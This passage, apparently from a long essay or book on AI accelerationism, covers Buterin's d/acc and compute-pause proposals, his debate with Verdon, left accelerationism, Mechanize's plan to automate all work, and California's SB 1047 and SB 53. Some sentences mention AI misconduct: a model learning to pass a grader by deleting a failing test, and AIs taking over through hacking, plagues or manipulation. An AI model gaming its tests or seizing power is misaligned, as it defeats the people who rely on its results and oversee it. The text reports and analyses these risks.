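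Any one of the three bodies could start a pause by refusing to sign. If each independently had a 50% chance of overlooking a real danger, the chance that all three would overlook it would be only 12.5%. But if each also had a 2% chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, such as a political quarrel, the chance of a needless shutdown would be almost 6% per year. A shutdown would also stop any medical research or weather forecasting that relied on the same hardware, so officials might hesitate to order one even when they had good reason.

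Buterin does not name the three bodies or explain who could question them. They would have control in Bovens's sense, and Verdon could fairly see this as the start of the world government he fears. Buterin's design limits their power by letting them only stop everyone's computing, which makes them less useful to a tyrant than a body that can choose who may compute. They could still threaten a shutdown to win concessions.

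Buterin admits that the scheme could not last. He expects that laptops will probably match today's supercomputers in five years. Better software would also shorten the pause. If it tripled what each chip could do every year, it would offset a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. Older hardware would have no secure chip. He wants to use the extra time to build defences, and thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. He has since moved closer to people who want AI slowed now. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports that he supports slowing the race to build data centres.

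### The debate with Verdon

In March 2026 Buterin and Verdon debated for about an hour and a half on a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm, released as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). The firm offered the recording to a wider audience on 9 April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Eddy Lazzarin, the cryptocurrency arm's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, hosted the debate. Lazzarin is also the guest on an episode titled "The Case Against an AI Pause", so he had a position on at least one of the questions.

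According to the published chapter timings, Buterin and Verdon spent about 21 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation. They spent 18 minutes on open source and running AI on one's own hardware, slightly longer than that on autonomous agents and artificial life, and eight minutes on whether to slow AI down. No chapter title mentions courts, regulators or liability, although institutions and regulation had been the longest topic of Verdon's debate with Leahy.

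a16z crypto presented the central question as whether people can steer acceleration. Buterin's essays depend on the answer being yes, and the ozone layer is his best evidence. Verdon has been inconsistent on the question, but his argument that nobody at the centre knows enough to steer well is a serious objection. D/acc requires less knowledge than a plan for the whole economy, because a government can pay for better air filters without predicting what AI companies will invent. It still needs somebody to judge which technologies protect people.

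Both men fear concentrated power. In its summary of the debate, a16z crypto describes d/acc as a call for more careful acceleration, to avoid both concentrated power and a loss of control. Verdon's horror of a world government suggests that he may fear concentrated power as much as Buterin does, but Buterin fears it in more forms. He distrusts governments, companies and armies, including American ones, and expects AIs to take power from humans if nobody prevents it. In 2023 he asked whether supporters of e/acc had to bet everything on America remaining good. Verdon relies on rivalry between companies and countries to keep each in check. Buterin argues that where attack is easier than defence, rivalry ends in catastrophe or in permanent rule by someone who claims to be everyone's protector.

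Buterin and Verdon come closest to agreeing on open source. Someone who runs an open model on her own machine does not depend on a company that could cut her off or read her messages, and outside experts can examine the model for faults. Both men want individuals to have such models, but they disagree about what must accompany them. Verdon wants to spread AI widely so that no one gets far ahead. Buterin thinks supporters of decentralised AI often neglect defence, and nobody can recall a model once attackers have downloaded it. In 2023 he wondered whether the public might prefer to ban the most advanced AI research and require all other models to be open source.

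They disagree much more about autonomous machines. Verdon would allow machines that want to survive, whereas Buterin does not want developers to create self-sustaining artificial life. Both expect humans to merge with machines, and Buterin hopes this will keep humans in charge.

By November Buterin was also arguing with people who take AI risk as seriously as he does. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, responds to Scott Alexander, the blogger who had been furious with Forbes for naming Verdon. Alexander wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the more responsible companies build dangerous AI before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin calls Alexander one of his heroes, but thinks the plan amounts to openly seeking to dominate, since in both cases a group decides that it is good and therefore ought to get ahead. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race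 Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he warned that such a race could make safety-minded laboratories distrust each other. He would rather see stronger defences everywhere, wider access to open models, and "split model weights", presumably meaning that no single company would hold all the numbers that make up a trained model. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also lists cryptographic checks and international oversight among his proposals.

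### What counts as defence, and who pays for it

An AI that finds security holes in software can help companies fix them or attackers exploit them. Buterin concedes that people will sometimes misclassify technologies as defensive or offensive, and that the right classification can change over time. He compares defence with freedom. People disagree about whether high taxes that fund a welfare state reduce or increase freedom, but they don't abandon the idea of freedom. This comparison is a good defence of d/acc as a general philosophy, but it is less helpful to an official deciding whether to fund a particular project. Some people also already use the label loosely, including d/acc supporters Buterin has come across who describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

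Buterin told 80,000 Hours that defence need not win in every field. Cannons made castles useless, but he was not sure that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. But strength in one field may not help in another; good encryption, for example, does not stop a virus. In his 2025 essay, he lists three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people. If the defence against each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 73%. If two defences improve to 99% and the third falls to 50%, that chance drops to 49%.

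Money may not go to defence either, because air filters, like the research Noah Smith wants governments to fund, benefit many people who do not pay for them. Buterin acknowledges that companies keep the leading work on vaccines and brain-computer interfaces proprietary, and that his dislike of central control rules out many ordinary ways of making money. Some private investors are interested. Entrepreneur First, which backs new companies, has run a programme for founders of defensive start-ups. But Balvi, one of the main funders of open-source biological defence, got its money from what Buterin calls an accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu.

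Buterin has spent years looking for a more dependable source. In quadratic funding, which he helped to develop, a sponsor tops up small donations so that a project receives

total = (√d₁ + √d₂ + … + √dₙ)²

where each d is one person's donation. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, provided the sponsor can afford it. If one person gives $100, the project gets only $100. The method rewards broad support, but critics found that it soon became a popularity contest, in which well-known apps did better than the obscure software they relied on.

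His newer method, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. He does not trust anyone's estimate of what a project is worth to humanity, and cites a study in which people offered about $80 whether they were saving 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Jurors answer a small random sample of the comparisons, competing AI models fill in the rest, and the models that best match the jurors determine the split. This may divide a fund more fairly, but it does not raise the money.

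### Holding a decentralised group to account

Buterin also learned from quadratic funding how badly decentralised groups can handle wrongdoing. When some Twitter influencers were among the highest earners in one funding round, he saw that participants could reward projects they liked but couldn't object to ones they thought harmful. For the next round he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and lots of people hated it. Buterin concluded, as his critics might, that designing decentralised ways to deal with harm is "socially a very hard problem", and that this is why even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

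Ethereum has a similar difficulty. A fairly small group of developers decides most technical changes on conference calls. For some of the most contentious decisions in 2016 and 2017, the community also consulted Carbonvote, a poll that weighted votes by how much of Ethereum's currency each voter held, so a few rich holders dominated the result. Buterin would now combine several signs of membership, such as attendance at events and past contributions. That might make the vote fairer, but someone who lost her savings through a bad decision still wouldn't know whom she could question or sue.

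His support for privacy makes this harder. He wants liability to fall mainly on users, yet he promotes tools that let users hide who they are, and he admits that if a user is anonymous, there may be nobody to pay for a catastrophe. He describes a design for a social network whose moderators could penalise people without learning their names. Suspending an anonymous account may be enough to stop a troll, but a court would need the user's name to recover the $100 million for the bank in the earlier example.

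## Two plans for automating all work: left accelerationists and Mechanize

Buterin says little about how people would earn a living if machines did most of the work. Two other groups want machines to do all of it, so they have had to think about the question. Left accelerationists want the public to control the machines and share the gains. The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, expect private companies to automate every job, and trust taxes, pensions and investments to spread the money.

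### What the left wanted

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They thought that climate change and financial crisis called for large-scale action, and that the left had retreated into marches and local experiments. They recalled that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes had expected people eventually to work only three hours a day. They complained that work had instead spread into every part of life. They wanted to keep the factories, networks and software that capitalism had built and put them to common use.

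The left accelerationists accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They argued that capitalism moves fast but in a fixed direction, and that real acceleration includes choosing the direction. They did not expect technology to end social conflict by itself, but they wanted more technology because they thought it would help their side win.

The manifesto is mostly about how the left could gain power. Srnicek and Williams explained what they would do with that power in their 2015 book *Inventing the Future*, in which they demanded full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic.

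The demands support each other. Someone with a basic income can turn down an unpleasant job, so an employer who wants it done must pay more or buy a machine. A shorter week makes labour scarcer, which puts similar pressure on employers. Automation then produces the wealth that pays for the income. Srnicek and Williams wanted everybody to receive enough to live on, in addition to existing public services, because a small payment that replaced those services could leave poor people worse off.

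The work ethic matters because voters who think people should earn their income are unlikely to support paying those who don't work. Andreessen, who rejects a basic income, thinks people need jobs to be useful and proud. Korinek (2022), in a working paper for the Brookings Institution, offers a compromise in which people who value the structure and purpose of a job could keep working for its own sake if wages fell sharply. Governments might encourage them if work also creates friendships or political stability. But Korinek suspects that in the long run society would do better to provide these benefits in other ways.

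Srnicek and Williams explain much more clearly than Andreessen or the founders of e/acc how ordinary people would gain, but they are less clear about who would own the machines. A government could fund a basic income by taxing private companies without changing who owns them. In the manifesto they go further and call for economic planning. They admire Project Cybersyn, Chile's attempt in the early 1970s to manage state industries through a telex network and a central computer. They attribute its failure to the political and technical constraints of the time. They do not answer Hayek's objection that planners know too little.

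### Secrecy and self-mastery

The manifesto is weaker on accountability. Srnicek and Williams wanted the left to stop putting democratic procedure first, and wrote that "secrecy, verticality [hierarchy], and exclusion" have a place in effective political action. They defined democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or discussion.

This definition makes it hard to tell when leaders have failed. A government could claim that it was increasing the people's mastery over society, and citizens who disagreed would need some procedure for questioning or removing it. Srnicek and Williams wanted any central authority to be legitimate and collectively controlled, but they named no election, court or auditor through which people would exercise that control, and declined to recommend any particular form of organisation.

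In their defence, the passage about secrecy concerns political tactics, and they added that secrecy should not be the only method. A trade union may hide its negotiating position from an employer and still meet Bovens's standard, because it has to explain the result to members who can vote out its leaders. The manifesto has no similar requirement for leaders to explain themselves to people who can remove them. Andreessen and Verdon often attack central planners who answer to nobody, and that criticism would be fair here.

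### Why left accelerationism faded

Some critics on the left doubted that anyone could turn capitalism's tools against it. *Critique of Accelerationism* contrasts the manifesto with the Italian theorist Franco "Bifo" Berardi, who thinks acceleration only makes capital more powerful. He recommends ironic detachment, the cultivation of art and a kind of therapy. Berardi has a point about tools, since a warehouse system built to time every worker's movements may be hard to use for anything else. But ironic detachment would not help the warehouse's workers get shorter hours or better pay.

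Srnicek and Williams knew they needed institutions. They wanted to bring the media closer to popular control, rebuild workers' power, and raise money from governments, unions, think tanks or rich supporters. They also wanted the left to copy the Mont Pelerin Society, a network of free-market thinkers founded in 1947 whose ideas influenced governments decades later, but no organisation on that scale appeared.

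Some of their most enthusiastic readers worked in the arts. Mohammad Salemy, a curator who interviewed them in *Speed Trials* (Salemy, Srnicek and Williams, 2015), called the manifesto a turning point in his research for an exhibition and a conference. These readers could spread the ideas but had little power over wages or taxes.

Similar policies came closer to government in 2019, when the British Labour Party promised a 32-hour average working week within a decade and a trial of basic income, but Labour lost the election heavily. Both ideas had many supporters who had never read the accelerationist manifesto.

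The name "accelerationism" also became a liability. Srnicek and Williams largely avoided it in *Inventing the Future* because people understood it in many different ways, and white supremacists and supporters of e/acc later adopted it. Arguments for basic income and shorter working hours continue the left's programme without the label.

### What Mechanize sells

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize in April 2025. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that measures and forecasts AI progress, and Besiroglu had co-founded it. Mechanize sells training environments to the leading AI laboratories. Its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, and it has started with software engineering.

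An environment is a simulated piece of office work. A model receives instructions and a working codebase, and might have to add a feature or find a bug. A program then grades the result. In reinforcement learning, the laboratory uses these grades as rewards, adjusting the model to make it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), one engineer takes about a week to build each task, and most of the effort goes into making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat. A model that could pass by deleting a test its code had failed would learn to do so.

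The founders called their potential market "absurdly large". They put wages at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). These figures describe what employers might save and roughly what workers would lose. AI companies could earn far less if several of them sold equally capable AI workers, because competition would push the price far below the wages they replaced, as it did with the cheaper tools in the earlier example based on Nordhaus.

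Many people who worry about AI were furious. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt advanced AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize* collects other reactions. Jan Kulveit, who researches AI risk, complained that the founders had no sensible answer to "gradual disempowerment", the danger that people lose influence bit by bit as institutions stop needing them. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it jarring that experts in measuring AI would use work they had done for the public to speed up AI development.

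Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another AI risk researcher among the critics, welcomed a push towards specialised AI, which he thought safer than a race to general superintelligence. Ngo replied that Mechanize's product was among the least specialised he had ever heard a company pitch. Its environments were supposed to train AI to coordinate with others, recover from setbacks and carry out long projects without clear criteria for success, which almost any job requires.

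Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had never belonged to the AI safety community. They also expected superintelligence no earlier than 2045, which made moving fast seem less dangerous to them than to their critics. Mowshowitz thought their decision made sense if their beliefs were right, but he thought many of them were badly wrong.

### The argument that nobody has a choice

In *The future of AI is already written*, a bolder defence published in October 2025, Mechanize's founders argue that people have almost no control over which technologies come to exist (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). On this view, known as technological determinism, Mechanize can only hasten full automation or wait for someone else to bring it about.

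They start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

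Such cases suggest that individual inventors are usually replaceable. They are weaker evidence that a whole society cannot decline a technology, because they include only inventions that people went on to make, and the ones people could have made but didn't are hard to list.

The founders also point out that isolated societies arrive at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, planned cities, tax officials and professional soldiers. But the Spanish also had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and within about two years Cortés and his local allies had taken the Aztec capital. The example supports the founders' warning about falling behind, and it also shows that who gets a technology first can matter as much as whether everyone eventually gets it.

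They then consider technologies that people have tried to restrain. In their view, countries could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas could replace it, but many built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. By that reasoning, the Montreal Protocol, Buterin's best evidence that people can steer technology, would be an easy case, because manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but its efforts collapsed within five years.

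The founders admit that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. They reply that cloning has been possible for only about a generation, and would take decades or centuries to give any country a large advantage. This is plausible, but it narrows their claim to saying that people cannot permanently give up a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Even for such a technology, they write, "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible."

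They argue that AI fits this description because it could raise output in almost every industry. They also think AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them, so companies that keep people in the process will lose to companies that don't. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

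Even if full automation is inevitable, Mechanize can bear responsibility for the result. A murderer is responsible for when and how his victim dies, even though everyone dies eventually. If Mechanize brought full automation forward by five years, it would share responsibility for five more years of the benefits and harms.

The essay offers two replies to this charge, though the founders do not present them as such. One is that others would do the work anyway, and the other is that speeding up full automation deserves praise because it would benefit people by bringing cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions now alive. These replies do not fit together well. Mechanize saves no lives if a competitor would have done the same work at the same time. If it does save lives by speeding up automation, then its choices make a difference, and it has to answer for any harm that the extra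 speed causes. The founders seem to believe that they can speed up automation, since they end by asking engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable".

*Human agency at stake*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability is what limits human agency. The concession by Mechanize's founders about delay and regulation also supports this view. Even if every country will one day have machines that can do all work, people can still influence when the machines arrive, who owns them and what happens to the workers they replace.

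### The Google deal

Mechanize did well financially in its first 16 months. It raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, and in August 2026 The Next Web reported that Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion to hire some of its roughly 35 staff and license its technology. In September, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider, said that Google had completed the deal. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in August, and more than ten engineers had reportedly followed. Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive.

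The price is evidence against the claim that someone else would have done the same work just as soon. Google is unlikely to have considered paying so much for people it could easily replace. The company was trying to automate software engineering, but its value came largely from human engineers who were unusually good at writing tests.

The deal also reduced Google's accountability. Both outlets point out that hiring a start-up's staff and licensing its technology avoids the antitrust scrutiny that a full takeover attracts. A competition authority could have demanded documents and blocked the purchase, although it would not have asked about lost jobs. The workers whose jobs Mechanize wants to automate were never its customers. A worker who is dismissed will also find it hard to say whether Mechanize, an AI laboratory or her employer was responsible, which is an example of the problem of many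 hands.

The critics failed to stop Mechanize, but events have supported some of their arguments. Ngo had warned that people who measure AI's most worrying abilities often end up advancing them, and Google wanted its recruits to help both evaluate and develop its models. Mowshowitz thought the founders' forecasts were much too slow. In an April 2025 podcast, the founders said that AI was not yet especially good at coding and would probably need another three to five years before it could act independently. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had drawn so many developers to their coding agents that Google was negotiating a billion-dollar deal to catch up. The founders expected an AI that can do everything a remote worker does to arrive between 2040 and 2045, and they could still be right. If that forecast is also too slow, people will have less time to arrange an income that does not depend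 on wages.

### Living without wages

When Besiroglu launched Mechanize, he said that human wages would rise because people would be worth more in roles that AI could not fill. Yet the company wanted to automate every role. He added that if wages did fall, people would have other income, such as rents, dividends and welfare payments. By October the founders no longer predicted that wages would rise. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly below the level needed to survive.

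Barnett had already made the case for this in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where he relied on diminishing returns. If a farm keeps hiring workers without adding land, each new worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Economists often approximate the same effect for a whole economy with a formula such as

output = L^0.6 × K^0.4

where L is the number of workers, human or artificial, and K is capital such as land and equipment. Suppose AI multiplies the workforce by 1,000 while capital grows tenfold. Output rises about 158-fold, but output per worker falls by 84%, and in this model pay falls with it. Better technology could push pay back up, and Barnett described his argument as "not airtight".

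Some work may also keep its value because a person does it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, where human performers are part of what the audience pays for even if robots could play just as well. Demand for such work might keep total wages above zero, but it would not help people who can't do that work.

Mechanize's founders compare the end of wages with the end of child labour. Machines made families rich enough to do without their children's earnings, and childhood became a time for school and play. But those children could live on their parents' wages. Full automation would end those wages too, so families would need support from outside.

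The founders expect adults to live partly on capital. Many families own a house or a pension fund, and if the economy grew enormously, even small holdings could provide a comfortable income. The founders admit that people with almost no capital might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". But they think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, because welfare spending in developed countries has risen over a century from less than 10% of national income to between 15% and 35%. They calculate that if output grew tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

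They offer Qatar as an example of this future. Migrants make up about 94% of the workforce there, and citizens enjoy minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. In the founders' comparison, AI systems would take the place of the migrants, and humanity that of the citizens. However, Qatar's state owns the gas that made the country rich, so the government did not have to persuade private owners to share it. The migrants are people too, and they cannot get most of the benefits. A worker in a poor country who lost her job to an American AI system might be in their position, producing none of the wealth and having no claim on it.

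### Replacing the lost wages

The founders' optimism is not absurd. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year, of which workers receive 60 in wages and owners of capital 40. Full automation then doubles output and eliminates wages.

| | Before | After automation | After a 30% transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfers | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Income left to owners | 40 | 200 | 140 |
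| Total | 100 | 200 | 200 |

A transfer of 30% of the new output replaces the wages workers have lost, and the owners still receive three and a half times as much as before. The share required is the old wage share divided by the factor by which output grows, so 6% would be enough if output grew tenfold. If output grew by only a fifth, the share would be 50%, and if wages disappeared before output grew at all, it would be 60%. A government would also have to keep paying for schools and hospitals after losing the taxes it now collects on wages.

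The calculation is for replacing workers' total pay, not each person's pay, so an equal payment to everybody would make a cleaner better off and a surgeon worse off. Workers would also become poorer relative to owners, because their share of all income would fall from 60% to 30%, even though together they could buy as much as before.

Inequality would depend on who owns the capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, note that capital has historically earned only 20% to 40% of income in developed countries, which has limited the effect of concentrated ownership. Under full automation, nearly all income would come from capital. If a tenth of the people in the illustration owned 70% of the capital, their income from it would rise from 28% of total income to 49%, even after the transfer. Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become still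 more concentrated as fortunes pass to heirs.

A government also can tax only the income within its reach. If a company in California automates call centres in the Philippines, workers there lose wages while most of the profits go to the United States. The Philippine government could tax the use of AI services, but that would make them more expensive for Philippine businesses. The United States could tax the profits, but its voters might not want to send the money abroad. Owners may also move their companies or data centres to places with lower taxes. The founders' promise to citizens of rich democracies leaves out most of the world's population.

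Even where a government can collect the money, owners might try to stop it. The founders reply that rich people have less political power than many suppose. They cite research that campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and argue that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they could. Pensioners are a good example for their side. They cannot strike, yet governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Voters who fear for their jobs could demand similar support.

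In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht sets out the darker view that workers won their rights because governments and owners needed them. Workers could strike, stop spending or, as a last resort, revolt. Once machines do the work and autonomous weapons do the fighting, owners and governments would have much less reason to give everybody else a good life. The history of welfare spending cannot settle which view is right, because every society in that history needed workers. Pensioners' votes count only while the government can enforce the result against the people who control the machines, and Trammell warns that concentrated capital would bring concentrated political and military power.

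This is a problem for the left's plan too. Srnicek and Williams wanted to rebuild workers' power and also to abolish the need for workers. If that power comes from the ability to stop work, workers would have to secure a basic income, or a share in owning the machines, before automation was complete. A later government could still cut a basic income, and recipients who no longer had jobs could not strike to defend it.

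## Legal responsibility for AI harm: SB 1047 and the campaign to override state laws

Workers who lose their jobs to a machine generally cannot sue its maker, because the law treats competition as fair. People whom an AI system injures, or whose property it damages, have a better chance, but it is uncertain how courts will apply existing law to AI developers. In 2024 California's legislature tried to settle part of this question in advance with Senate Bill 1047, written by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have made developers of the largest models answerable to the state for guarding against disasters. Andreessen's firm and other investors fought it, and the governor vetoed it. Investors then turned to the federal government to stop other states from passing similar laws.

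### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered very few companies. It applied to a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A company that retrained someone else's covered model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. A start-up that only built an app on another company's model did not count as a developer.

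The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A developer was not responsible when its model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

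Before training a model, the developer had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangers. Before releasing the model, it had to run the tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. Each year an outside auditor would check its compliance and a senior executive would sign a statement about it. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and could not punish employees who reported problems. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, summed up most of these requirements as having a policy, telling the state what it was, and following it.

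If a developer broke these rules, the attorney general could sue for damages and ask a court to order changes. If the violation had harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also impose a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for later violations. This arrangement fits Bovens's definition well, because the developer had to explain itself to officials who could demand its unredacted documents and take it to court. The bill also imposed some control in advance by banning unreasonably risky releases, but it did not require developers to get a licence. The developer would decide itself whether a model was safe enough, and might have to defend that decision later.

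Accelerationists who worry about regulators policing AI development could at least see who those regulators would be under SB 1047. A nine-member board would approve changes to the bill's definition of a covered model. Its members would include someone from the open-source community and someone from the AI industry, and none could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The governor and legislative leaders would appoint the members and could remove them.

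The bill also included a small social programme. It asked officials to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give academic researchers and start-ups the kind of computing power that large companies already had. This part would take effect only if the legislature later funded it.

### The case against the bill

Investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, led by Garry Tan, opposed SB 1047. Opponents argued that the law should punish people who use AI harmfully, not those who build the models. They reasoned that a fraudster commits the same crime whether he writes his emails by hand or with an AI, and that a company training a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything its customers will do with it.

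Ben Horowitz made a related argument in July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. In a podcast quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), he criticised President Biden's AI policy and compared regulating AI for fear of a future sentient model to banning cars in case somebody built an uncontrollable one that drove at 500 miles an hour. "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," he said.

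His comparison with cars supports both sides. Nobody banned cars over imaginary harms, but the law holds manufacturers responsible for faulty brakes as well as drivers for speeding. Only the manufacturer can test the brakes before selling the car, and an AI developer is similarly well placed to find out whether its model would help someone attack a power station. SB 1047 applied only to extreme harms, so developers would not have had to anticipate every minor misuse, such as a fraudulent email.

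The objection about open source was harder to answer. A company that lets anyone download a model loses control of the copies, and users can strip out its safeguards. The bill partly accounted for this by requiring a shutdown switch only for copies that the developer still controlled. But it also required developers to assess, before release, what people might do by modifying the model. A cautious company might keep its model closed, which would hurt the small firms and researchers who relied on free models. Verdon and Buterin, who both favour open models, would have reason to worry about that. On the other hand, if a freely available model could help someone black out a city, its developer would have more reason to be careful before releasing it, because nobody could recall it.

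Opponents also said that existing law was enough. Negligence law already requires people to take reasonable care, and fraud and hacking are already crimes. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill would devastate AI development, because if developers already owe a duty of reasonable care, the bill's central demand should add little to their burden. Developers could still object to the new audits, reports and penalties, which would cost money even if a model never hurt anyone.

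Senator Wiener replied that people had often waited for technology to cause harm and then wrung their hands. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported him. In his office's statement after the veto, Wiener praised the large laboratories' promises to reduce risks but said that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public".

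### Who would answer for $600 million of damage?

Suppose criminals subscribe to an AI model through a small online service. The model gives them precise instructions, unavailable anywhere else, for breaking into a California power company's control systems. They destroy $400 million of equipment, and the resulting blackout costs shops and factories another $200 million in lost business. The developer spent $150 million on computing to train the model.

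| Rules | Who would answer | To whom | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer | The attorney general, through a court | Failing to take reasonable care |
| Use-based rules | The criminals, and perhaps the online service | Prosecutors and victims | Carrying out the attack, or breaking rules on supplying AI |
| Negligence law | Anyone whose carelessness contributed | The victims, through a court | Losses that the carelessness caused |

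Under SB 1047, the court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. A careful developer might have owed nothing, while a careless one would have faced a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation. That is only 2.5% of the damage, so the threat of damages on top of the penalty would have mattered much more. The developer could not have used a contract to shift its liability to its customers. Only the attorney general could have sued over the attack under the bill, but the power company could still have sued under other laws.

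Use-based rules would work well only if the police caught the criminals and the criminals could pay $600 million, and both are unlikely. The online service might have broken a rule about checking its customers, but as a small firm it could not pay for much of the damage either. Buterin's proposal to place most liability on users has the same weakness.

The developer could be liable for negligence, but the power company would have difficulty proving it. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, was careless and thereby caused the damage. The developer would blame the criminals. Courts sometimes hold a careless party responsible for someone else's foreseeable crime, but the outcome would be uncertain. If the power company had neglected its own security, a court could reduce its compensation. The shops might recover nothing, because courts often reject claims for lost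 business when the claimant's own property is undamaged.

The power company would also need to find out what the developer had known. Any test results would be in the developer's files, and perhaps nobody had run the right tests. SB 1047 would have required the tests, the records and a published account of how the developer handled risk. Opponents who said existing law was enough overlooked that these documents would make that law much easier for victims to use.

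### The veto and the weaker law that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before protecting people, but he objected to the bill selecting models by size and cost. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse, and that the bill could therefore give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes him as saying that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

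Newsom was right about small models. State officials could have changed the threshold for computing operations every year, but the bill let the $100 million minimum change only with inflation, so they could never have covered a cheap model built to design viruses. His complaint about basic functions is weaker, because a developer would test its model for critical harms before release and would not have to repeat the tests whenever someone asked it for a recipe. Wiener observed that the governor's criticisms were at odds, since he faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much.

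A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. While SB 53 was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that state legislators had responded to the fight over SB 1047 by focusing more on transparency and less on liability. New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around rules that require developers to adopt and publish such safety plans.

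Under SB 53, California could now penalise the developer in the $600 million example up to $1 million per violation for breaking its published commitments or hiding an incident, but it could not use the law to recover the cost of the damage. A developer that fell short of ambitious commitments would be in a worse position than one that met modest ones. Still, victims and journalists can check a developer's conduct against what it published, and a company that ignored its own safety plan would find it harder to persuade a court that it had been careful.

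### The campaign for a federal override

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, appeals to AI companies because a model on the internet reaches every state, so its developer may have to follow the strictest rules in the country. This is harder for start-ups, which can afford fewer lawyers than Google. But a federal law that cancels state rules without replacing them reduces companies' legal responsibility nationwide.

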